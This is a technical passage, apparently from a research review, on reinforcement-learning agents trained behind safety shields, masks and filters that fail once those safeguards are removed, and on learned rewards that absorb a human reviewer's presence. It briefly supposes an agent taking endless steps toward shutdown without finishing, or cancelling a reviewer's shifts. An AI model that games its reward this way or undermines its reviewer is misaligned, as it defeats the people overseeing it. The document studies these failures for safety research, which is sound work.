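| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 | 39.1 | 93.3 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 | 60.3 | 97.5 |
| Permissive informed shield | 741 | 925 | 45.1 | 96.9 |

With the shield on, the four agents won about equally often, and chance could explain the differences. With it off, the agent trained without a shield won 172 more games than the agent trained behind the ordinary strict shield. Anyone choosing between the agents by their training curves would have been misled, because every shielded agent earned more during training than the unshielded one.

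The agent trained with a shield did badly after the shield was removed because it had never experienced the bad outcomes of the blocked actions, so it couldn't learn from them. Ordinary Q-learning fails because of the same lack of overlap when a supervisor blocks an action every time.

The informed shield gives the agent a penalty to learn from when it chooses a blocked action, but this recovered less than half of the lost wins. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. An unshielded agent loses points when it crashes, whereas the informed shield penalises a choice that might lead to a crash several moves later, which may make the danger harder to learn. The penalty is also 100 points for every blocked corridor, whether the risk is 2% or 90%, so the agent can't learn which corridors are worse. It needs to know this once the shield is gone and every corridor carries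 some risk.

### Why a mask teaches the agent nothing about invalid actions

In games with many possible commands, developers often use a mask to exclude commands that the rules don't allow. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain what this does to learning. Suppose a policy gives four actions equal scores, so that each has a probability of 0.25. It picks the first and earns a reward of 1. The update is then proportional to

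$$[\,0.75,\; -0.25,\; -0.25,\; -0.25\,]$$

The chosen action becomes more likely and the others less likely. If a mask excludes the third action, the remaining three have a probability of one third each and the update is

$$[\,0.67,\; -0.33,\; 0,\; -0.33\,]$$

The third action's score doesn't change. The agent gets no direct evidence that the action is bad in this state, however long training lasts.

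Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game, with a mask that let them give orders only to units that existed. With the mask, the agents scored 40 on every map size tested. Without it, the same agents scored 33.5 on a 4×4 map, 25.9 on a 10×10 map, and about 17 on both 16×16 and 24×24 maps.

Larger maps are harder because they have more wrong squares to choose from. The agent has to choose a square that contains one of its units, and it usually has two units. If the policy scores the right square 5 points higher than every other square, the right square is $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as any other single square. On a 4×4 map, with 15 other squares, the agent picks the right one about 91% of the time. On a 24×24 map, with 575 others, that falls to about 21%. The mask had hidden this weakness by removing nearly all the other squares from the choice. In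 the experiment, out of at most 200 orders per game, the agents wasted about 64 on invalid squares on the smallest map and 150 on the largest.

These agents still did better than most agents trained without a mask, which Huang and Ontañón penalized for each invalid order. The best of the penalized agents also reached 40 on the smallest map, but none averaged more than 1 point on the larger maps because they hardly ever found a reward. An invalid order in this game only wastes a turn, so an agent that makes many mistakes can still collect some reward.

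Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found a much larger drop in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Their best masked agent scored 45.6 with the true mask and −0.9 without it, while an agent that never had a mask scored 43.9. In a simpler game, where the agent opens doors along a corridor, masked agents fell from nearly perfect scores to between 0.1 and 0.3. The published table lists these low scores under "predicted" masks, although these agents had no trained predictor, so it isn't entirely clear what replaced the true mask. The size of the drop may therefore not be comparable with that in the strategy game.

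In the masked agents, the network's internal activity in states where an action was valid correlated at about 0.8 or more with its activity in states where the action was invalid. The mask already blocked invalid actions during training, so the network didn't have to learn to tell these states apart.

Training without a mask has its own problem. An agent that tries to descend where there are no stairs learns to do so less, and because the network shares parameters between states, it also becomes less likely to descend when it first reaches a staircase. If the updates lower the action's score at the staircase by a total of $K$, and there are $n$ actions, Zabounidis and colleagues prove for a simplified network that

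$$P(\text{descend at the staircase}) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

With 43 actions, lowering an action's logit by a total of 5.5 reduces its probability from about 2% to less than one in 10,000. The unmasked agents in Craftax reached that level within 50 million frames and took more than 100 million frames to recover.

Zabounidis and colleagues therefore kept the mask during training but also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, giving most weight to predictions that would change what the agent did. The agent scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with its predicted one. With a more standard weighting, it scored only 21.2 with predicted masks. This method replaces the safeguard with a learned copy, so the result doesn't show how the agent would do with no mask at all. Training the copy also requires correct validity labels, which are easy to get in a game but harder to get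 for commands on a company's database.

### Cars, drones and walking robots

In an early test of a filter that replaces unsafe actions, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (*ShieldNN*, 2020) trained simulated cars to drive along a road with pedestrians standing on it. The filter corrected the steering whenever a car was about to get too close to a pedestrian. Each car then drove 200 test runs. With the filter on, neither the car trained with it nor the car trained without it hit anyone. With the filter off, the car trained with it hit a pedestrian in 44% of runs, compared with 8.5% for the car trained without it.

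The second car had still learned something about avoiding pedestrians, because a third car, which had trained on an empty road, did worse and hit a pedestrian in 99.5% of runs without the filter. One likely reason is that the reward included a term for keeping away from obstacles, which taught the second car something about danger even though it almost never had a collision in training.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried to make the filter unnecessary after training. Their main comparison uses a simulated robot that moves to a goal among obstacles. The filter limits the robot's speed towards the nearest obstacle or wall to $\alpha h$, where $h is the distance to it and $\alpha$ is a fixed number, so the robot must slow down as it approaches. Any proposed action that would break this limit incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. The table shows how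 often the robot reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Once the filter was removed, the robot that had trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with no protection. Adding the penalty prevented this, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the combination lets a robot absorb the safety rule. But the penalty alone did almost as well, and the difference of 0.8 points could be due to chance in a test of 1,000 environments. The penalty therefore accounts for nearly all the success without a filter in this test. The filter prevented accidents during training and may have made the robot more robust. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's movement in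 training, the combination reached 91.7% without the filter and the penalty alone 87.6%. A humanoid robot they trained with both also climbed real stairs without a filter.

The size of the penalty matters a great deal. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, a simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. The reward measured only how closely the drone followed the path, with a maximum of 250. The penalty was a weight times the squared size of each correction.

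| Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

An engineer who tuned the weight with the filter on would choose 1, because it gives the highest return. But the drone with that weight loses 85% of its return when the filter is switched off. The drone with a weight of 10 loses nothing on average, and it was only 3.4 points worse with the filter on.

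Even the drones whose return stayed the same without the filter broke the safety limits, though less often with a larger weight. The reward didn't count these violations. A critic that correctly predicted a return of 210.7 with the filter on would therefore still be right on average with it off, and its estimate would not show that the drone had begun to fly outside its limits.

Penalties worked better for these robots than for the Snake agents, probably because of how the penalties were designed. The robots' penalties grew with the size of the correction, so a slightly safer proposal drew a slightly smaller penalty and the robot could improve step by step. The robot in the navigation task can also avoid penalties by always proposing a permitted speed, while a snake has to predict what its opponent will do.

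### Sudden and gradual removal

The most encouraging results come from Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They used the policy-gradient method REINFORCE to train agents for 5,000 episodes in six small grid worlds. The agents could see only part of their surroundings and had to avoid traps, collisions or running out of fuel. Some agents had a shield throughout, some never had one, and others had one for the first 1,000 episodes. For this last group, the shield was then either switched off at once or applied with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. Each episode could contain at most one safety violation.

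| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

The agents whose shield was suddenly removed had no violations before the removal, but 1,867 in the remaining 4,000 episodes, or in about 47% of them. The agents that never had a shield had violations in 63% of all episodes. Sudden removal was dangerous, but the agents still ended up safer than those that never had a shield, which is the opposite of the Snake result.

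The most important difference is probably that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the shield was removed. They had thousands of episodes in which unsafe actions had real consequences, and the reported counts therefore combine the damage at the moment of removal with the recovery afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues tested each Snake agent without further training, so it had no chance to correct what it had learned behind the shield.

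The unshielded agents in the grid worlds were also much weaker competitors. Rewards there are rare, and an agent that crashes early seldom finds one. In one world, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield and reached the goal after about 47 with one. The shield gave the agents early experience of success, which they kept after it was removed. In Snake, the unshielded agent could earn points from apples and learned to play well. Weak competitors also explain why the masked agents in the strategy game looked good on large maps, where the agents they were compared with had learned almost nothing. The learning algorithms differed too, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Testing the grid-world agents at episode 1,000, with the shield off and learning stopped, would show how much of their advantage came from learning after the shield was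 removed.

Gradual removal works by restoring overlap. If an agent proposes ten unsafe actions per episode and the shield lets 1% of them through, the agent experiences about one every ten episodes, with the full penalty. It can then learn to stop proposing such actions before the shield is removed completely. Orseau and Armstrong let some interruptions fail for a similar reason. The count during learning is low partly because the shield was still working some of the time, so the 5 violations after learning are better evidence.

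The method still requires some accidents. Twenty-seven violations are harmless in a grid world, but a company would be unlikely to accept 27 deleted databases. The method also requires training to continue while the shield is gradually removed.

### Filters that are meant to stay

Much recent work avoids the problem by never removing the filter. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes between adding a filter only after training, training with the filter on, and training with it on while also giving the agent information about the filter's corrections. It warns that an agent trained in the second way may come to rely on the filter.

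In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the agent relies on the filter by design. The paper proves that if a filter prevents every violation and otherwise restricts the agent as little as possible, an agent trained behind it converges to the best policy that satisfies the safety rules. The agent needs no knowledge of the filter, but the guarantee holds only if the same filter stays on after training. A policy that steers straight at a wall can be optimal in this sense if the filter always replaces that command with a good turn.

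*FAITH* likewise leaves safety out of the task reward. A separate safety critic learns from stored experience, including unsafe and near-unsafe moments, and helps train the filter. Most of what the system has learned about danger is therefore in the filter and its supporting networks, so removing the filter would remove that knowledge too.

Reliance on a safety filter may be weaker when overrides hurt performance, because the robot then has an incentive to avoid them that it otherwise lacks. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for competitive games and keeps the same filter during training and use. An opponent can exploit a robot whose filter keeps interrupting it, so the robot learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

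Shields are also becoming easier to add. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that builds a shield from a model of the environment and connects it to standard training programs. In the paper's demonstrations, shielded agents learn faster and have fewer accidents than unshielded ones. These results come from training, when the Snake agents also looked better with a shield, so they don't indicate how the shielded agents would behave if the shield were removed.

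### How wrong were the value estimates?

The scores give a rough estimate of the forecast error, assuming that a critic correctly predicted the average undiscounted score with the safeguard on. The real critics may have been less accurate, and those trained with penalties were predicting the score minus the penalties. The table compares the forecast error with the policy loss. A negative loss means that the agent did better than one trained without the safeguard. Each row has its own units.

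| Agent | Forecast error | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Snake, strict shield (points) | 54.2 | 39.1 |
| Snake, strict informed shield (points) | 37.2 | 17.9 |
| Strategy game, 24×24 map (points) | 22.6 | −16.9 |
| Craftax, mask only (points) | 46.5 | 44.8 |
| Robot navigation, filter only (percentage points) | 60.1 | 12.7 |
| Robot navigation, filter and penalty (percentage points) | 6.3 | −41.3 |
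| Drone, penalty weight 1 (points) | 182.9 | 190.9 |
| Drone, penalty weight 10 (points) | 0.0 | 11.4 |

The two errors often differ widely. In the strategy game, the value estimate would have been more than twice the true score, yet the agent was far better than agents trained without a mask. For the robot trained with only a filter, most of the drop was forecast error. Its success rate fell by 60 points, but a robot trained without a filter would have succeeded only 13 points more often than it did without its filter. An engineer who saw only the policy loss would greatly underestimate the forecast error.

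These scores are averages over whole games or flights, so they don't show where the errors occur. A critic may be nearly right in open space and badly wrong next to an obstacle, where the filter used to act.

Two of the experiments also added a filter to an agent that had trained without one. In Snake, the average reward rose from 78.1 to 96.0, so an estimate that was accurate before the change would have been 17.9 points too low afterward. For the drone, the return fell from 222.1 to 200.2, so such an estimate would have been 21.9 points too high. The Snake shield prevented losses that the reward counted. The drone's filter kept it inside limits slightly smaller than the path it was supposed to follow, and the drone's reward gave no credit for staying within those limits. Whether a new safeguard makes an old estimate too low or too high therefore depends on whether the reward includes the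 harm the safeguard prevents.

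## Do rewards learned from human choices record what people want or what they expect to happen?

In the shielding experiments, programmers wrote the rewards. Removing a shield could make a value estimate wrong, but it didn't change what the reward measured. When developers instead fit a reward to people's choices, the reward itself can depend on a safeguard, because people often choose based on what they expect to happen next. If they expect a reviewer to catch mistakes, the learned reward can include the effect of the reviewer's work, and it will then be wrong after the reviewer leaves.

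### What people weigh when they compare clips

Developers usually show a judge two short clips of an agent at work and ask which she prefers. They then fit a reward function $r$ with a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which a clip's score is the sum of its rewards. If clip $h$ passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and clip $h'$ through $s'_0, s'_1, \dots, s'_{T'}$, then

$$P(h \text{ preferred to } h') = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T'-1} r(s'_t,a'_t)\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

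Researchers call the sum a partial return because it covers only part of the task, so the model leaves out everything after the clip ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows the problem with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids the crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape lowers the second clip's return and the crash happens too late to count, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

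They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. An action's optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, measures this shortfall. It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the others. The regret model replaces each reward in the formula above with the corresponding advantage.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, instead keep the rewards and add the judge's forecast of what will follow. The score is then the bootstrapped return,

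$$r(s_0,a_0) + r(s_1,a_1) + \dots + r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1}) + V(s_T)$$

where $V(s_T)$ is how much future reward she expects from the clip's last state. Her forecast may be wrong, whereas the regret model assumes that people recognise the best action.

Knox and colleagues tested the regret model on people recruited online. Participants learned a delivery game in which a van earns 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and incurs a penalty for every move. Fifty people who passed a comprehension check gave 1,812 judgements on pairs of clips. The regret model predicted these judgements with an average log loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Its improvement over partial return was modest, roughly equivalent to giving a person's actual choice a probability of 57% instead of 54%. However, a separate test confirmed that the values of a clip's first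 and last states influenced choices independently of its partial return. The game involved no chance, so the results can't show whether people judge a decision or its outcome.

Suppose a judge watches a clip that ends after the coding agent issues a command but before any result appears. If she expects the reviewer to catch 95% of failures, the risky command scores 3.31 more than the safe one under either alternative model, and she picks it about 96% of the time. If she knows the reviewer has left, she still wants the same things, but the risky command scores 6 less than the safe one, and she picks it about once in 400 comparisons.

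### How a forecast becomes a reward

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when people choose by bootstrapped return and a developer fits the standard model anyway. The learned reward $\hat r$ may then mix up what people want for its own sake with what they want because it leads to something else. They say that $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, after rescaling by some $c > 0$ and shifting by some $k$,

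$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta\, V^*$$

for a number $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1, which they call the degree of conflation. With $\beta = 1$, the supposed reward function is really a value function.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which this extreme case occurs. Judges compare pairs of single steps that start in the same state, so the reward for the starting state cancels. What remains is the difference between the judge's forecasts for the two states that the steps lead to. The standard model has no term for forecasts, so it can reproduce her choices only if

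$$\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s'_1) = V(s_1) - V(s'_1)$$

If chains of such comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data $\hat r$ equals $V$ plus a constant.

The theorem holds for any forecast $V$, right or wrong. Suppose judges believe that a nightly backup protects a database. They will rate a state with deleted files almost as highly as one with the files intact, so the learned reward will be almost as high for both, even if the backup later stops or never existed. Unlike a critic, a fixed reward function isn't updated while the agent trains, so such errors remain.

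A reward of this kind can fail badly even when the world doesn't change. In an example by Marklund and colleagues, an agent moves between a common state, an intermediate state and a goal. The reward is 0 in the common state, $-1$ in the intermediate state and a large amount $M$ at the goal. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$. From the intermediate state, the agent can move to the goal or stay where it is. The goal always leads back to the common state. The table gives the rewards and values for $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$. Because the task never ends, values measure reward above the best long-run average, with the common state's value set to 0.

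| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

An agent that always tries to move on spends about 15 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 19 points every 17 steps, or 1.12 per step. If developers use the values as rewards, the same behaviour scores only 2.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state scores 16.8. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

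Much less conflation has the same effect: a degree of about 0.13 is enough with these numbers, and about 0.002 is enough with $M = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}000$. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree, however small, the agent ends up with the worst result once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. The example depends on a goal that the agent can't revisit often and a promising state where it can stay. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both features, and an agent trained on a learned reward there climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Similarly, if people want an agent to shut down, a reward for each step towards shutdown may give it a reason to keep taking such steps without ever finishing.

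The definition is strict, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards are ever an exact mixture of this kind. When judges compare longer clips, the standard method recovers some combination of reward and value, not just the value function. The theorems therefore show how the error arises and how severe it can be, but not how common it is.

### Why regret-based choices do less harm

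Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) report a more reassuring result in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. If people choose by regret and a developer fits the standard model, the learned function approximates the optimal advantage rather than the reward. An agent that treats the exact advantages as rewards still learns the best policy.

In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages. The highest total an agent can collect is therefore 0, which it gets only by always taking a best action. This holds for any discount factor and any distance to the goal, because each action's advantage already reflects its long-term consequences. In the three-state example, moving on from the intermediate state has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of −2.12, so the agent moves on.

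The two results differ because of what the learned function scores. A value function used as a reward rewards the agent for being in a promising state, and the agent can collect that reward repeatedly. An advantage function gives no reward for being in that state and penalizes actions that fail to make progress. The regret and bootstrapped-return models predict the same choices when both clips start in the same state and transitions are deterministic, because regret then equals the value of the starting state minus the bootstrapped return. Whether the agent gets stuck can therefore depend on whether the developer fits a score to states or to actions in states.

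In practice the learned advantages contain errors, so the highest advantage in a state may not be exactly 0. If the advantages around some loop of actions have a positive total, the agent can repeat that loop forever and never finish its task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish even where it should continue. Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds. In 75 of them, treating the learned advantages as rewards led to a different result from taking the action with the highest advantage. The loop totals correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75 runs.

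The reassurance holds only while the dynamics stay the same. With the reviewer present, the best choice is worth 9.31, so the safe command has an advantage of $6 - 9.31 = -3.31$ and the risky one has an advantage of 0. After she leaves, the true advantages are 0 for the safe command and −6 for the risky one. An agent that keeps the old scores still picks the risky command and gets 0 instead of 6. Retraining it without the reviewer doesn't help if it trains on the same scores.

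Regret-based choices may also lack the information a developer would need to correct the scores. A judge who considers only the quality of decisions gives the risky command a score of 0 under review, even if the clip shows the reviewer missing a failure and the database being lost, because she thinks the agent made the right choice and was unlucky. Her choices therefore don't show how much worse a missed failure is than a caught one, and the value of the risky command without review depends heavily on that difference. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

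### Fitting wishes and forecasts separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting the judge's reward function and her forecast together, as separate parts of the bootstrapped return, and then keeping only the reward function. Their main theorem gives conditions under which this works. The judge's preferences between complete futures must follow some reward function. She must also compare clips by imagining how each would continue, using one consistent set of beliefs under which a clip's effect on the long run eventually fades. If the fitted reward function and forecast then reproduce all her preferences between clips, the reward function ranks complete futures correctly, even if her beliefs are false.

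A test of the method used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5×5 grid and stay there. One knew the walls were solid. The other believed the robot could leave through one wall and reappear on the opposite side, so she thought every corner was close to the goal. They made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, but real people may not.

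For the reviewed command, a successful fit would assign 10 to the completed risky job, −2 to a caught failure and −100 to a missed one. It would separately record that the judge expected failures to reduce the reward by 0.69 on average. When the reviewer leaves, the developer replaces that forecast with the new expected loss of 10 and gets the correct value of 0. Duflo and colleagues did the same when they replaced the pay rule in their model of the Rajasthan teachers. The developer has to know how often commands fail. The judges must also have compared some clips that show missed failures, because otherwise the figure of −100 would be a guess.

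Large differences between the judge's forecasts for the two clips made the reward harder to learn, because they dominated her choices. Marklund and Van Roy found that learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the forecasts then cancelled out. A developer could, for example, compare a run that damages a file and restores it with a run that never damages it. This approach alone can't measure how bad permanent damage is, since a run that loses a file for good never ends in the same state as one that keeps it.

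A model with a separate forecast also works if people ignore the future and choose by partial return, because the fitted forecast can be zero everywhere. It is less reliable if people choose by regret. Marklund and Van Roy find that all three methods can then learn the wrong reward if people have false beliefs about the environment. The human data from the delivery game fit regret better than partial return, but they don't show whether regret or bootstrapped return describes people better when their beliefs are false.

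### Why some altered rewards survive a change

Using advantages as rewards is a special case of reward shaping, in which engineers add extra rewards to speed up learning. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 which additions are harmless. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and set

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each step adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts that of the current one. Over a whole run, the potential added at one step cancels the potential subtracted at the next:

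$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy's return from $s_0$ changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If nothing is known about the dynamics, only these additions are certain to preserve the best policy. When $\Phi = V^*$, the new reward, averaged over the possible next states, equals the optimal advantage.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a shaped reward can nevertheless fail when the dynamics change. Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ always led to the state $T(s,a)$ during training, and the learned reward takes only the state and action as input:

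$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

The old dynamics $T$ are now part of the reward. If the action starts leading to a different state, the agent still receives the potential of the state it used to lead to, so the terms no longer cancel.

In the reviewed command example, the result depends heavily on what the reward takes as input. With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of 9.31 at the start and 0 at the end, a reward that scores the risky command by its outcome gives the same values as the critic's advantages in the original example, which average 0 under review and −9.31 without it. A reward that takes only the command as input keeps the average of 0 learned under review, even after review is removed.

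| What the learned reward scores | Safe command | Risky command with review | Risky command without review | Choice without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The command, shaped | −3.31 | 0 | 0 | Risky |
| The outcome, shaped | −3.31 | 0 | −9.31 | Safe |
| The outcome, unshaped | 6 | 9.31 | 0 | Safe |

The first two rows use the same shaping, but only the reward that takes the outcome as input leads to the right choice after the reviewer leaves. An agent trained on that reward must still experience some unreviewed failures, or have a model that predicts them, before it can learn to avoid the risky command.

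### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Developers can also learn a reward by watching an expert do a task, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning, but many rewards explain the same behaviour. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a set of possible dynamics, if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They prove that a learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, and is therefore disentangled, if both rewards depend only on the state, the learned reward explains the expert's behaviour, and all the states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

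They also state the converse, that a reward which carries over to all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is too strong if read literally, because shaped rewards that take the next state as input preserve the best policy under any dynamics, as the outcome scores did in the command example.

Their method, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), trains one network to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's and trains the agent to make this harder. The first network's score for a step has the form

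$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

If the world is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ recovers that reward and $h$ recovers the value function, each up to a constant. The developer keeps $g$ and discards $h$, much as Marklund and Van Roy discard the forecast.

Fu and colleagues learned rewards in one environment and trained new agents on them in another. In a maze, they moved a wall so that the agent had to go round it on the other side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently led agents to the goal. Rewards that also took the action as input encouraged agents to follow the old route, which was now blocked. In another test, the researchers shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to run. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130.3, compared with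 315.5 when trained on the true reward. A policy copied directly from the expert scored −58.8 and didn't move the robot forward at all.

Tests in the original environment would not have revealed this difference, because AIRL and the direct copying method did about equally well there. The state-only restriction sometimes even lowered AIRL's score, as on a running task called Half-Cheetah, where it fell from 1,839.8 to 891.9. One plausible reason is that the true reward in that task depends on more than the current state, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

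### How different do the conditions have to be?

The linking condition is enough when every action has one definite result, but not when results depend on chance. In the command example, a clean run, a caught failure, a missed failure and a completed safe job are all linked because they can all follow from the same starting state. But an expert's choices under review show only how the risky command's average result compares with the safe command's. Many different sets of scores for the four results would explain those choices equally well.

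A later condition handles chance correctly. Let $T_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$. Two state-only rewards explain the same behaviour if they differ by $\gamma T_a f - f$ for some function $f$ of the state, and this difference must be the same for every action. Write $D_a = T_{a_1} - T_a$ for the difference between the first action's table and that of action $a$. Then $D_a f = 0$ for each action. The reward is known up to a constant exactly when only constant functions satisfy these equations, which means

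$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} D_{a_2} \\ \vdots \\ D_{a_n} \end{pmatrix} = |\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states. The rank counts the independent comparisons that the actions make possible. With a starting state and four results, the command example needs a rank of 4, but its two commands differ only at the start, so the rank is 1.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) proposes a simpler test that uses only the average transitions under the expert's policy. The test doesn't check whether different actions have different results. The command example passes if each job leads back to the start, even though the expert's behaviour doesn't determine the reward.

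Watching experts under different dynamics can supply the missing comparisons, as Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show. They assume that experts choose better actions more often but not always, with a known degree of randomness $\lambda$. A single expert with policy $\pi$ is then consistent with any value function $v$ at all, since one can always set

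$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Two experts who share a reward but face different dynamics must give the same $r$, which restricts their value functions $v^1$ and $v^2$. The reward is known up to a constant if and only if

$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_n} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_n} \end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

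There are $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknown values, and one degree of freedom always remains because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. The test requires accurate transition probabilities because small errors in them can change a matrix's rank.

Two experts are not always enough. Suppose one works with the reviewer and the other without her, both with $\lambda = 1$. They choose the risky command about 96% and 0.25% of the time, so its average advantage over the safe command is 3.31 and −6. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the scores of a clean run, a caught failure and a missed failure, all measured relative to the safe command. Then

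$$0.9x + 0.095y + 0.005z = 3.31, \qquad 0.9x + 0.1z = -6$$

The true scores are $x=4$, $y=2$ and $z=-96$. But $x=0$, $y=38$ and $z=-60$ also satisfy both equations, even though they make a caught failure the best result, which is absurd. A third expert whose reviewer catches 70% of failures wouldn't help, because her equation is a weighted average of the first two. The choices of an expert on a more reliable system would distinguish the two sets of scores. If only 2% of commands fail and nobody reviews them, the risky command is better by 2 points under the true scores, while the safe command is better by 1.2 under the false ones.

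For many purposes the developer can leave the scores uncertain. Both sets give the same value for the risky command at every catch rate, as long as 10% of commands fail. Rolland and colleagues derive a general condition under which a reward learned from several experts leads to the best policy in a new environment, even if the experts don't fully determine that reward. This agrees with Marschak's maxim that a forecaster needs to know only what the change affects. A developer could learn enough from these two experts if they expect only the amount of review to change, but not if they also expect the failure rate to change.

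Some ambiguities about the reward remain no matter how many experts one observes. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state, as the weather does. A reviewer's shifts may also change this way. An expert who can't influence the shifts behaves the same whether or not she likes having the reviewer there. The ambiguity does no harm while the agent can't control the shifts, but if a new system lets the agent cancel one, the learned reward gives no reliable guidance on whether it should.

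### Choosing which conditions to demonstrate

Expert demonstrations are hard to collect, so it matters which dynamics the expert gives them under. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) lets the learner choose from a fixed set of dynamics. The learner first requests demonstrations under each in turn, until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide the choice. After that, it requests demonstrations under the dynamics that would reveal most about the reward where its estimate is still most uncertain. The method measures how much the dynamics would reveal by how strongly the best policy under them would respond to small changes in the reward.

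After the initial phase, the loss from using the learned reward under the worst of the available dynamics provably shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many dynamics the set contains. Under dynamics outside the set, a second error can remain because some aspects of the reward matter there but don't affect the expert's behaviour under any of the available dynamics. More demonstrations within the set can't reduce this error. Thousands of demonstrations with a reviewer present could therefore leave as much uncertainty about how bad an unreviewed failure would be as a few dozen would.

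In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, Villin and colleagues gave each learner 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 dynamics, then tested the learned rewards under 1,000 new dynamics. In one kind of set, all the dynamics differed from each other to a similar degree, while the other kind included some that were nearly alike and others that were very different. The table gives the worst loss in value, multiplied by 100.

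| How the learner chose | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| One set of dynamics throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Each in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Each in turn, then the most informative | 2.9 | 13.6 |
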